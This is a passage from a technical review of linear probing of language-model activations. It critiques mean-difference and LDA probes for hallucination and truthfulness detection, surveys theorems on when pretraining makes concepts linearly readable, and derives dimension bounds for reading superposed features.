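They conclude that a single mean shift overwhelmingly dominates the signal. The mean difference alone recovers 78% of the above-chance AUROC of unpenalised logistic regression, but AUROC compresses differences near its upper limit. If the scores in each class are Gaussian with equal variance, the mean difference alone leaves about twice the error of the best probe. Its AUROC of 0.834 corresponds to an error of about 25% at the best threshold, and the best probe's AUROC of 0.952 corresponds to about 12%.

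The direction accounts for less than 3% of the total variance. An average direction in a layer with 4,096 activations accounts for only 0.024%, so this direction could still be one of the more variable ones. Its share of the variance matters mainly when the activations are compressed without using labels. On TruthfulQA, a probe on the five directions of greatest variance scored 0.795, while one on five directions chosen with the help of the labels scored 0.926.

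The mean difference seems fairly well estimated. Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA into two parts with different question categories, and the mean differences from the two parts had an average cosine similarity of 0.85. If the parts were equally large and differed only by sampling noise, a direction estimated from a full training fold would have a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the true direction.

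#### What shrinkage LDA explains

Shrinkage LDA raises the score from 0.834 for the mean difference alone to 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap to penalised logistic regression. This improvement measures the benefit of using the covariance, because the baseline is the raw mean difference, which ignores the covariance even though one of the paper's tables labels it "Fisher". Lee and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to the difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix in high dimensions, but that difficulty would show up in a comparison between LDA with and without shrinkage.

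The size of the training folds gives good reason to expect that difficulty here. With five-fold cross-validation, a training fold has about 3,300 examples from TruthfulQA, 4,700 from FaithDial and 16,000 from HaluEval. On TruthfulQA, the sample covariance has no inverse in any of the three models. For FaithDial with 4,096 activations, the Marchenko–Pastur interval runs from about 0.004 to 3.7, so sample variances that should be equal can differ by a factor of 900. The fall to 0.790 after whitening fits this explanation, because whitening enlarges the directions whose variance the sample underestimates.

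The remaining gap, from 0.920 to 0.952, may reflect departures from the Gaussian model, since tests rejected normality for both classes in all nine conditions. Tuning may also explain part of it. Lee and colleagues set the logistic penalty to a value that worked best across datasets. For LDA they used the Ledoit-Wolf method, which chooses the shrinkage that should make the covariance matrix most accurate, though this doesn't necessarily make the probe most accurate.

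### Why removing the mean difference must remove the signal

The most striking result in the table is the drop to 0.499 when Lee and colleagues removed the mean difference by projecting every activation vector onto the directions perpendicular to it. They took this as confirmation that the signal depends on the direction of the mean difference. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had earlier proposed the same projection to hide a protected attribute, such as gender, from linear classifiers.

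*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that predicts the collapse for any data distribution. All classes have the same mean activation if and only if no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant predictor, for any convex loss. The activations need not be Gaussian, and the classes may have different covariances.

If the classes have the same mean activation, no linear predictor can achieve a lower convex loss than the best constant. Every linear predictor then gives the classes the same average score, and by Jensen's inequality, the average loss within each class is at least the loss at that score. Replacing the predictor with that constant score therefore never increases the loss. Conversely, if the means differ, adding a small weight along their difference to the best constant predictor lowers the logistic loss, because the positives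 then score higher on average than the negatives.

Lee and colleagues estimated the difference between the class means separately on each training fold and projected it out, so the two classes in the fold have exactly the same mean. The theorem therefore applies to the training set itself. With or without a penalty, logistic regression achieves its lowest loss with all weights at zero, which gives every example the same score and an AUROC of 0.5. The nine reported values lie between 0.490 and 0.506, and small numerical errors in the fit could account for the deviations from 0.5.

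On TruthfulQA there are fewer training examples than the 4,096 dimensions, so a linear probe can normally fit any labels. After the projection removes one direction, no linear probe can separate the classes, because every linear score has the same average in both.

The collapse would therefore have occurred even if the mean difference were nearly useless as a probe. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, the mean difference alone has an AUROC of 0.61 and LDA has 0.92. Projecting out the mean difference leaves one direction, along which both classes have the same distribution, so the AUROC falls to 0.5. The remaining direction had helped LDA only by cancelling noise along the one removed.

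For the same reason, the collapse cannot rule out an artefact, although Lee and colleagues list it among five observations against the possibility that the probes respond to superficial features. Removing the mean difference would reduce a linear probe to chance even if the labels recorded the length or style of an answer. A second control, in which they subtracted each class's own mean, gave 0.503 and has the same limitation.

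#### Losses and rankings

The theorem applies to convex losses, and AUROC is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the classes correctly when their means are equal. Suppose every negative example scores 0, while 90% of positives score 1 and 10% score −9. Both classes average 0, so logistic regression cannot improve on a constant. Yet the score has an AUROC of 0.9, and a threshold of 0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced set correctly. A few extreme positives pull the class mean far from most of the class, a weakness that the 2022 paper on mean projection also warns about.

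An AUROC of 0.5 after the projection thus shows only that the probe fitted by logistic regression ranks examples no better than chance. Another linear score on the remaining activations might still be informative, and so might a non-linear classifier.

#### Evidence that could have come out differently

Other experiments by Lee and colleagues are more informative about the geometry. A small neural network with 256 hidden units, trained on the full activations, came within 0.002 of penalised logistic regression in all nine conditions. This result does not follow from the theorem, and it is fairly good evidence that non-linear structure adds little in this design.

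They also report that the 20 largest eigenvalues of the two classes' covariance matrices were nearly proportional, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 on TruthfulQA. This is weaker evidence, because eigenvalues measure how much the data vary but not in which directions. If one class had variances of 100 and 1 along two axes and the other had 1 and 100, the eigenvalues would match perfectly, but a non-linear classifier could still tell the classes apart even if their means were equal.

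They tested whether the direction affects the behaviour of Qwen2.5-7B. Pushing the activations further towards the hallucinated class made the model's choices on TruthfulQA less truthful, and projecting the direction out made them more truthful. The mean difference also worked better for changing behaviour in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. When the two directions disturbed unrelated text equally, their best truthfulness probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. A researcher may therefore need one direction to detect a concept and a different one to change how the model behaves.

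All of this applies to answers that the model reads. In a small pilot, the mean difference from paired examples had an AUROC of 0.477 on answers the model wrote itself.

### LDA with a million examples

If noisy covariance estimates limit linear probes, much larger training sets should help. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, using three smaller models with 2,048 to 3,072 activations per layer. They sampled 32 answers to each of 20,000 trivia questions and fitted LDA to as many as 1.22 million examples.

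For Llama-3.2-3B, the Marchenko–Pastur interval is 0.37 to 1.94 with a random subset of 20,000 examples and 0.90 to 1.10 with the full training set. Using the full set raised test AUROC from 0.557 to 0.610 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.599 to 0.632 for Qwen2.5-3B. Covariance estimation therefore limited performance at 20,000 examples, even with 6.5 to 10 examples per dimension.

With the full data, shrinkage made almost no difference. The Ledoit–Wolf method gave a shrinkage weight below 0.0001 at every layer tested, and tuning the weight on validation data improved test AUROC by at most 0.01. Full shrinkage, which ignores all correlations between activations, lowered validation AUROC from 0.61–0.77 to 0.52–0.65. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that the covariance contributes a lot to a good linear probe.

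The 1.22 million examples are not independent, because about 60 come from each question. The Marchenko–Pastur interval and the Ledoit–Wolf weight both assume independence, so they probably make the covariance estimate look more accurate than it is. The tuned weight does not assume independence, so it is better evidence that little estimation error remained.

A neural network with three hidden layers still outperformed full-data LDA by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC, whereas Lee and colleagues found no advantage for a non-linear classifier. Model size and the source of the answers may explain some of the disagreement, but the labels also differ in a way that matters for the equal-means theorem.

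Bhandari and colleagues appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was right. The positive class contains correct answers marked "True" and wrong answers marked "False", and the negative class contains the other two combinations. This prevents the probe from succeeding based on the answer's wording or length alone.

It also makes the task hard for a linear probe. If the activations simply add a direction for the answer's correctness to one for the appended word, the four combinations form a square with matching labels at opposite corners, like the earlier statements about cities with and without "not". Both classes then have the same mean, so no linear predictor can do better than a constant prediction. A neural network can still recover the label by combining the two directions.

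The linear probes scored above chance, so the models must represent some of the agreement between answer and word directly. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their neural network probe may be computing the rest itself. Its advantage over LDA is therefore weak evidence that correctness is stored non-linearly. If the same activations were labelled only for correctness, their class means could differ greatly.

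## Pretraining objectives that provably make concepts linearly readable

The results so far either compare a fitted probe with the best linear probe on the same activations or assume that a good probe exists. Whether a good probe exists depends on how the network learned its activations. Theorists have proved that one does, under certain conditions, for networks trained with contrastive learning, supervised learning on many tasks, or next-token prediction. Each proof starts from a model of the data and shows that a successfully trained network must have one layer from which a linear function can recover certain concepts.

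### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network, without labels, to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar activations to copies of different images. These copies, such as crops or versions with different colours, are called augmentations or views. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a linear probe can then recover the classes. Earlier proofs assumed that two views are roughly independent once the class or some hidden variable is known, which is unrealistic for two crops of one photograph.

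Their data model is the augmentation graph. Its vertices are all possible views, and the weight between two views is the probability that a random image produces that pair. Views of two very different bulldogs may have no direct link, but a chain of views of intermediate bulldogs connects them. A dog view and a cat view rarely have a link, because hardly any image could produce both.

The network minimises the spectral contrastive loss,

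−2·E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²],

where f(x) is the vector of k activations for view x, x⁺ is another view of the same image, and x⁻ is a view of an independently drawn image. The first term rewards similar activations for views of one image. The second penalises overlap between unrelated views.

Minimising this loss is equivalent to factorising a matrix. Let w(x) be the total probability of view x and w(x, x′) the weight between two views. Let Ā be the matrix with entries w(x, x′)/√(w(x)w(x′)), and let F have one row √w(x)·f(x) per view. Expanding ‖Ā − FFᵀ‖²_F gives the loss above plus a constant. The best approximation of Ā by a matrix of the form FFᵀ uses the k leading eigenvectors of Ā, so the columns of the optimal F span the same space as those eigenvectors. The network may learn a rotated version of the eigenvectors, but a linear probe can undo the rotation.

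Suppose there are only two dog views and two cat views, all equally common. Eighty percent of the images produce both views of their own class equally often, 16% produce a single view, and 4% are ambiguous, producing one dog view and one cat view equally often. The row of Ā for the first dog view is (0.58, 0.40, 0.01, 0.01), and the eigenvalues of Ā are 1, 0.96, 0.18 and 0.18. The first eigenvector is the same for all four views, and the second is positive for dogs and negative for cats. With k = 2, training therefore gives both dog views the activations (1, 0.98) and both cat views (1, −0.98), up to a rotation. A probe with weights (0, 1) separates the classes perfectly.

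However, if the first view in each class is a left-hand crop and the second is a right-hand crop, no probe on the same network can tell left from right, because the two crops of each animal have identical activations.

The general proof relies on how rarely the label changes along an edge of the graph. Let α be the error rate of the best classifier that predicts an image's class from one view. In the example α is 2%, since the ambiguous images produce a view of the wrong class half the time. The classifier's predictions for two views of the same image differ with probability at most 2α. Any part of the predictions that lies outside the k leading eigenvectors would change often along edges, so this part must be small. If there are two classes, all views are equally common, and γ is the (k + 1)-th eigenvalue, the best linear function of the activations matches the predictions with a mean squared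 error of at most α/(1 − γ). In the example this bound is 0.02/0.82, or about 0.024, but the actual error is zero because the example is symmetric.

HaoChen and colleagues' main theorem replaces the eigenvalue with a property of the graph. In any division of the views into i groups, some group has the largest share of its edge weight leading outside it. The smallest value this largest share can take, over all divisions, is ρᵢ. In the example, ρ₂ is 0.02 but ρ₃ is 0.42, because a third group has to split one of the clusters. For r classes and k ≥ 2r, the error of the best linear probe is at most of order α/ρ², up to logarithmic factors, where ρ is ρᵢ with i equal to k/2 rounded down. The bound is useful only once k/2 exceeds the number of clusters. The labels need not match the clusters one to one, so the theorem also covers a probe for "dog" if each breed forms its own cluster.

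#### How many labels the theorem requires

With finite data, two more terms appear in the bound. One covers the unlabelled images and depends on the complexity of the encoder, the network that computes f. It also divides by the square of an eigengap of Ā, so it can become vacuous when the relevant eigenvalues are nearly equal. The other covers the n labelled images and is of order

r·C·√(k/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n),

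where C limits the size of the probe's weights and must be at least 2(k + 1) divided by the k-th eigenvalue. The number of labels is therefore polynomial in k, r and 1/error. It does not depend on the encoder's complexity, because the labels only have to determine the linear readout.

With the required C, the number of labels grows like k³, although HaoChen and colleagues describe it as linear in k. For ten classes, k must be at least 42. If the unspecified constant and the k-th eigenvalue are both 1, reducing the first labelled term to 0.1 takes about 3 billion labels. The theorem's main contribution is proving that a good readout exists. Given that, the general bounds for a 42-dimensional probe give much lower label counts.

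Nobody can measure α or ρ for real photographs, because the graph contains every possible view. HaoChen and colleagues proved that the assumptions hold in one synthetic case, where each class is a smoothly distorted Gaussian cloud and the augmentation adds a little noise. In linear-probe tests, features trained with their loss matched or outperformed those from several strong methods. These results show that the loss is practical, but they don't test the assumptions about the graph.

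### Training on many labelled tasks

A supervised network can share its hidden layers among many tasks and give each task its own linear readout, or head. A linear probe for a new concept is then one more head. In *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020) analysed when the shared layers work for a task the network was not trained on.

They assume that the labels of every task, including the new one, depend on the input only through the same r features. In their simplest case, these features are a projection of d inputs onto r dimensions, and task j follows a logistic model with weights aⱼ on them. The first stage fits the shared projection and t heads to n examples per task. The second freezes the projection and fits a new head to m examples. Up to logarithmic factors, the excess risk on the new task is at most of order

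(1/ν)·(√(dr²/(nt)) + √(r/n)) + √(r/m).

Only the last term depends on the number of new labels, and it contains r instead of d. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, a classifier trained on the raw inputs would need about 256 times as many labels to make the corresponding term equally small.

The quantity ν measures task diversity and is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of aⱼaⱼᵀ over the training tasks. Suppose r = 2 and half the tasks have weights (1, 0) while the other half have (0, 1). Both eigenvalues of the average matrix are 0.5, so ν = 0.5. If the weights are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) instead, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, so ν = 0.01. The pretraining term becomes 50 times larger, and offsetting that takes 2,500 times as many examples per task. This is a conditioning requirement like the one on the activations' covariance matrix, but applied to the set of tasks. If no training task uses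 a feature, ν is zero and there is no guarantee for a concept that needs that feature.

For general losses and heads, Tripuraneni and colleagues call tasks (ν, ε)-diverse if a learned representation's error on the worst new task is at most its average error on the training tasks divided by ν, plus ε. They also apply this to deep networks with linear heads, but there they require well-conditioned activations as well. In all these cases, a good linear readout of the true features exists by assumption. The theorem shows that a representation fitted to the training tasks also has a good linear readout, provided the fit finds the global minimum of the training loss.

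#### What gradient descent learns

Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, drop the assumption of a global minimum and analyze the gradient steps. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The inputs are Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, and each task's label depends, possibly non-linearly, only on the signs of r fixed projections of the input. An example is parity, which records whether the number of negative signs is even. With two signs, parity has the same square layout as the cities example, so it is not linearly readable.

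Their diversity condition is that a random task gives any two different sign patterns the same label with probability one half. Training takes one gradient step on the heads and then one on the hidden layer. After the first step, each head is proportional to the average of the hidden activations, each multiplied by its input's label for that task. Substituting these heads into the loss leaves a term that rewards similar activations for two inputs in proportion to how consistently their labels agree across tasks. The labels always agree if the inputs share all r signs, and otherwise agreements and disagreements cancel. Multi-task training therefore behaves like contrastive learning in which inputs with the same r signs are matching pairs. The second step nearly eliminates the hidden weights along the other d − r directions.

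This isolates the relevant directions but does not make every function of them linearly readable. Collins and colleagues therefore add a second hidden layer with random weights and fit a linear head to its output. With N labelled examples from a new task, the expected loss is at most about exp(r⁵)/√N, where the exponent omits constants and logarithmic factors. This bound does not contain d, the number of inputs, but the proof requires both d and the width of the random layer to be exponentially large in r⁵. Even for r = 3, exp(r⁵) is about 10¹⁰⁵ if the omitted factors are 1. The bound is therefore too large to use for choosing a sample size, though the result does explain how tasks shape a representation.

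Collins and colleagues also show why one task is not enough. With r = 3, a random parity task does not depend on at least one of the three signs with probability 7/8, so a network trained on it cannot reliably learn the missing direction. In a simulation with 32 inputs and three relevant directions, the hidden layer recovered those directions more accurately as the researchers divided a fixed total number of examples among more tasks.

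### Next-token prediction

A language model's last layer produces activations f(x) for a context x. A softmax then assigns each possible next token y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·u(y)), where u(y) is a learned vector for that token. The difference between the log-probabilities of two tokens y₁ and y₀ is therefore f(x)·(u(y₁) − u(y₀)), which is linear in the activations.

Suppose a text is either French or English, and the context affects the next token only through the language. Suppose also that "le" appears only in French and "the" only in English. The true log-probability of "le" is a constant plus the log-probability that the text is French, and the same holds for "the" and English. Subtracting the second from the first gives the log-odds of French plus a constant. If the model predicts the next token perfectly, a probe with weights u("le") − u("the") computes these log-odds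 exactly.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, extend this argument to many concepts that tokens reveal only partly. In their data model, a set of discrete hidden concepts c generates both the context and the next token, and the two are independent once c is known. The concepts may influence each other in any way. The theorem has the form

f(x) ≈ A·(log p(c | x) for every combination c) + b.

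The activations are thus approximately a linear transformation of the log-probabilities of the concepts given the context. Such results establish identifiability up to a linear map, meaning that training determines the activations except for an unknown linear transformation.

The proof starts from Bayes' rule. For any combination of concepts c,

log p(y | x) = log p(y | c) + log p(c | x) − log p(c | x, y).

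Averaging over c with weights p(c | y), and subtracting the result for a reference token y₀, leaves a constant, a remainder from the last term and a weighted sum of the log p(c | x). In a layer with d activations, d further tokens give d such equations, which determine f(x) if the differences u(yⱼ) − u(y₀) are linearly independent. Liu and colleagues call this the diversity condition. It resembles task diversity but is weaker, because it only requires the smallest singular value of the matrix of differences to be nonzero. A value close to zero would greatly magnify the remainder.

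#### When the remainder is small

Liu and colleagues prove that the remainder vanishes when three conditions hold. First, the context and next token together must almost determine the concepts. Second, the selected tokens must carry almost the same evidence about the concepts. Third, the concepts' log-probabilities given the context must hardly depend on which of these tokens follows.

The second condition is awkward because comparing tokens that carry almost the same evidence gives little information about the concepts. Suppose a concept is present half the time. Token y₀ is equally probable either way, while y₁ is 2% more probable than y₀ when the concept is present and 2% less probable when it is absent. If the context raises the concept's probability from 0.001 to 0.999, the true difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities changes by 0.040, but the formula without the remainder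 gives 0.138. The gap of 0.098 is small in absolute terms, as the theorem guarantees, but more than twice the true change. The formula is exact in the French example, where the two tokens carry opposite evidence.

A linear probe would still work in both examples, because the difference between the tokens' log-probabilities increases with the concept's probability. So a concept can be linearly classifiable even when the activations are not approximately linear in its log-probability.

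#### From directions to classification

According to a corollary, if two contexts differ in only one concept, the difference between their activation vectors depends only on that concept in the limit where the context completely determines the concepts. A linear classifier can then separate the members of each such pair. This is weaker than a guarantee that one probe works on all contexts. If one pair has scores of 0 and 1 and another has 10 and 11, the positive example scores higher in both pairs, but no single threshold separates the positives from the negatives. A probe that works on all contexts must also cancel the influence of every other concept. That may be impossible, because A has to compress one log-probability per combination of concepts, or about 134 million for 27 yes-or-no concepts, into d activations.

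Liu and colleagues tested the corollary with counterfactual pairs for 27 concepts in several families of language models. They compared the difference vector for each concept with the weights of linear classifiers trained on the same pairs. Each classifier aligned well with its own concept's difference and much less with the others. This agrees with the corollary but is weak evidence for the theorem, because a classifier trained on a pair tends to align with that pair's difference whether or not the theorem holds, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.016.

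#### Enough dimensions for the labels

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove an exact version for supervised classification. They assume that an invertible function turns hidden variables z into the input, and that the true class probabilities are a softmax of W\*z, where W\* is a fixed matrix. Let q be the rank of W\*, after subtracting the average row, which does not affect the probabilities. If the layer has at least q activations, every global minimum of the training loss has the form

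h(z) = Az + v(z), with UA = W\*,

where U is the matrix of output weights and v(z) is a part of the activations that U ignores.

At the minimum of the loss, the network's class probabilities equal the true ones, so the log-ratios between classes also match, which gives Uh(z) = W\*z. The part of h that affects the output is therefore linear in z, however complicated the layers below are. A probe can recover any weighted sum of the hidden variables whose weights are a linear combination of the rows of W\*. With two classes whose log-odds are z₁ + z₂, the theorem guarantees a readout of z₁ + z₂ but not of z₁ alone, because the inputs z = (3, −3) and z = (−3, 3) have the same class probabilities and the network may give them identical activations.

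With fewer than q activations, the network cannot match all the probabilities, and the optimal activations are generically a non-linear function of z. Zhou and Klindt confirmed this threshold in simulations with q = 8. A non-linear encoder achieved a lower loss than a linear one when there were fewer than eight activations, and both reached almost zero excess loss when there were eight or more.

Next-token prediction is also classification, with one class per token, but the theorem may not apply to language models. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, q can be far larger than 4,096. If the true log-probabilities of the tokens need more dimensions than the last layer has, the theorem's condition fails. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the model predicts the true probabilities exactly.

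#### A bound that includes the labels

Neither identifiability theorem gives the number of labels a probe needs. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) adds this result for probes that classify a token from its context, for example as a place name. Tokens that favour the same class appear in similar contexts, so accurate prediction gives them similar vectors u(y). In the context "traveled to ___", the evidence for a place is roughly the total probability of all place names. If their vectors are nearly equal, this total is close to one exponential times a factor common to all classes, so the log-evidence is approximately linear in f(x).

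Wang's bound on the probe's excess error, relative to the best possible classifier of any kind, contains the sum of four terms:

- the model's token-prediction error;
- a linearisation error, which grows with the distance between the vectors of tokens that favour the same class;
- a mismatch between this token evidence and the actual labels;
- an estimation error proportional to 1/n.

More labels reduce only the last term. The theorem also requires well-conditioned activations and assumes that the probe's contexts follow the same distribution as the pretraining contexts.

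Because of the linearisation term, the bound is small only under very strong assumptions. Suppose the token prediction is perfect, labels are unlimited and match the evidence, and tokens of the same class appear in identical contexts. Suppose also that a token counts as favouring a class if it has that label more than 90% of the time, and that the theorem's unspecified constants, including the exponent in its margin condition, are all 1. The bound is then about 1.6, which is vacuous. Reducing it to 0.1 would require raising the 90% threshold to about 98.7%.

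### What the theorems assume about training and labels

The table compares the conditions under which each result guarantees a linear readout.

| Result | Training | Diversity or structure | Readable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaoChen and colleagues | global minimum of the contrastive loss | few, internally well-connected clusters | classes that rarely share views |
| Tripuraneni and colleagues | global minimum over all tasks | task weights cover all r features | linear functions of the shared features |
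| Collins and colleagues | one gradient step on heads, one on hidden weights | balanced agreement across tasks | any function of r signs, after a random layer |
| Liu and colleagues | exact next-token probabilities | linearly independent token differences | concepts that affect the next token |
| Zhou and Klindt | global minimum of the classification loss | at least q activations | combinations of the rows of W\* |
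| Wang | small next-token prediction error | similar contexts for tokens of one class | classes that the plausible next tokens reveal |

A low training loss may be far from sufficient for the identifiability results to apply, because they depend on log-probabilities. If a token's true probability is one in a million and the model predicts one in a billion, its log-probability is wrong by 6.9, but the expected loss rises by only about 0.000006. Rare tokens can therefore distort the linear relationship without noticeably affecting the loss. Wang's theorem makes this problem explicit by requiring the prediction error to be smaller than the frequency of the rarest token, which is at most 0.000008 in a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

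How well the labels align with the data model is just as important. A contrastive encoder may discard the distinction between left and right crops, and a language model may discard a property that never changes the next token. None of these theorems guarantees that a linear probe can recover such a concept, even if training is perfect. For example, a model trained on text that contains both true and false statements will retain information about truth in its last layer only if that information helps it predict what comes next, and a theorem can't establish that from the training objective alone.

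### The layers the theorems cover

All these guarantees concern the layer on which the objective or the new head acts. For a contrastive network this is the encoder's output, and for a language model it is the last layer before the token probabilities. The multi-task results cover the shared layer beneath the heads, and Collins and colleagues add their random layer to it. Many probes use other layers, such as the Llama-3-8B truthfulness probe mentioned at the beginning, which used layer 12 of 32.

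*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing theorems about linear concepts in language models apply only to the last layer, whereas experiments usually find the best linear readouts in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, probes for hallucination, sycophancy, truthfulness and similar concepts worked best at the 15th layer. The non-linear representations in the survey appeared most often in the last layer. The survey lists the reason for this pattern as an open problem.

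A guarantee for the last layer doesn't necessarily apply to earlier ones, because the layers in between can turn a non-linear arrangement into a linear one. A probe can also work well on a middle layer but poorly on the last, since later layers can discard information that doesn't affect the output.

The accuracy of a linear probe also depends heavily on the choice of concept. According to the survey, linear probes on a model trained on records of the board game Othello were only 62% to 75% accurate when they classified stones as black or white. Probes that classified stones as the current player's or the opponent's reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A stone's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the current player and whose turn it is, which again produces the square layout that a linear probe cannot separate.

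## How many concepts can be read linearly from one layer

A guarantee for one concept does not determine how many concepts the same layer can hold. Language models seem to represent far more concepts than the few thousand activations in a layer. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the directions of different concepts are not all orthogonal, so a probe for one concept also responds to others. Recent theorems give the number of dimensions a layer needs for linear probes to work, which depends heavily on whether the probes have to work for every combination of concepts or only for typical ones.

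In these theorems, a feature is a number zᵢ(x) that depends only on the input, such as 1 if a text mentions a cat and 0 if it doesn't. There are m features, and an input is k-sparse if at most k of them are non-zero. A model might have features for 100,000 concepts, with 20 of them non-zero for a given sentence.

### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers have often treated as equivalent. The first is linear representation, meaning that the activations are a weighted sum of feature directions:

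h(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + … + zₘ(x)aₘ.

The vector aᵢ is the representation vector of feature i, and the m vectors form the dictionary. The second claim, linear accessibility, is that each feature can be read back with a probe vector bᵢ, meaning that bᵢ·h(x) is within ε of zᵢ(x) on every allowed input. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Hänni and colleagues defined a similar property in 2024.

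The probe's reading is zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) plus the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over every other active feature j. The product bᵢ·aⱼ is the interference of feature j with probe i. An accurate reading requires bᵢ·aᵢ to be close to 1 and the total interference from the other active features to be small.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose a layer has two activations, and the features have representation vectors a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. With a_cat as the probe for "cat", a happy text without a cat would score 1, the same as an unhappy text with one. The probe vectors b_cat = (1, −1) and b_happy = (0, 1) avoid this because each is orthogonal to the other feature's representation vector. A happy text about a cat has activations (2, 1), and both probes correctly return 1.

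The example also suggests why the mean difference changed a model's behaviour more than the best probe did in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. If the two features vary independently, the difference between the class means for "cat" is a_cat. Adding a_cat to the activations raises the "cat" reading by 1 and leaves "happy" unchanged, whereas adding the probe b_cat raises "cat" by 2 but also lowers "happy" by 1.

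Exact probes exist for up to d features if their representation vectors are linearly independent, but with more than d features some interference is unavoidable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the smallest case, in which a single activation h = z₁ − z₂ stores two yes-or-no features. If each feature is independently present in 1% of texts, the best linear estimate of z₁ explains only half of z₁'s variance, and making the features rarer does not change this. A ReLU decoder explains 99%, because it errs only when both features are present.

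A good linear classifier can exist even when the regression score is low. In the same example, the rule "z₁ is present if h exceeds 0.5" is wrong on only one text in 10,000.

### Reading every sparse combination

If the decoder may be non-linear, a classical theorem from compressed sensing (the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) shows that, for suitable directions, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover every k-sparse set of feature values exactly. One such decoder is basis pursuit, which finds the feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activations. The quantity k log(m/k) is roughly the logarithm of the number of ways to choose k features from m.

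Features can be recovered only if their directions are suitable. Shi and colleagues describe three directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, that sum to zero. A text with all three features at equal strength has the same activations as a text with none, so no decoder can distinguish the two.

Linear probes need more dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that, at a fixed error ε, on the order of k² log m are sufficient and nearly as many are necessary.

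#### Why k² log m dimensions are enough

The construction uses random directions aᵢ whose entries are each 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, so every aᵢ has length 1. The probe vector bᵢ equals aᵢ. If no two directions have an inner product larger than ε/k, then k active features can add at most ε to any reading.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that one pair of directions exceeds ε/k, and a union bound covers all the pairs. The construction succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

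d = (2k²/ε²)·(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)).

Suppose k = 20, m = 100,000, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. An error below 0.5 is just enough for a threshold to separate a feature with value 1 from an absent one. The formula gives about 88,000 dimensions, only slightly fewer than the 100,000 that would give every feature an orthogonal direction and eliminate interference. Superposition is more useful when m is much larger. For a trillion features, the same formula gives about 192,000 dimensions.

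#### Why nearly as many are necessary

Probes can avoid the overlap between representation vectors, as in the cat example, so showing that some directions must overlap in a small layer isn't enough to limit how many concepts can be read linearly. Garg and colleagues construct a case where the overlap is large. Take nearly orthogonal unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ, p and q, and define representation vectors aᵢ = cᵢ + 3p and probe vectors bᵢ = cᵢ + 3q. Any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, while a feature's own representation and probe vectors have a cosine of only about 0.1. The interference bᵢ·aⱼ (for i ≠ j) is still small, because the cᵢ, p and q are all nearly orthogonal to one another.

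The cosine between two feature directions is thus a poor measure of interference, though this arrangement requires vectors about three times as long. If all the vectors have length close to 1 and the permitted error is small, each probe vector must nearly equal its representation vector, and different features must be nearly orthogonal.

The proof of the lower bound arranges the products bᵢ·aⱼ in an m × m matrix. The vectors have d coordinates, so the matrix has rank at most d. Its diagonal entries are close to 1. Alon (2003) proved that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries everywhere else must have a high rank. So if d is too small, some pair of features must interfere by more than ε/k.

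A single such pair does little harm, because a reading fails only when about k of these errors add up. Garg and colleagues therefore apply Alon's theorem to every group of m/(4k + 1) features, which is 1,234 features in the worked example. Each group must contain an interfering pair. By Turán's theorem, which relates the number of links in a network to the size of its largest unlinked group, there must then be so many interfering pairs that one probe has at least 2k interfering features. At least k of them push its reading in the same direction. On an input where exactly those k features are active at full strength, the reading is off by more than ε. Avoiding this requires a dimension of at least the order of

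(k²/log k)·log(m/k).

This requirement still holds when the probe has a bias and an activation function. Garg and colleagues prove the same bound for yes-or-no features when each probe only has to put its score on the correct side of a threshold. An activation function that never decreases preserves the order of the scores, so if its output separates texts with the feature from texts without it, the linear score already separates them. Similarly, the ReLU in the one-activation example improved the estimated value but not the classification.

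#### What the lower bound implies for real layer sizes

The lower bound contains an unspecified constant, so it does not give a number of dimensions for the worked example, but a cruder bound on the rank does. An n × n matrix with ones on the diagonal and no other entry larger than η has rank at least n/(1 + (n − 1)η²). For groups of 1,234 features, η is 0.05, which is ε/k divided by the smallest permitted diagonal entry. With this bound, the same proof shows that at least about 300 dimensions are necessary, far fewer than the 88,000 that are sufficient.

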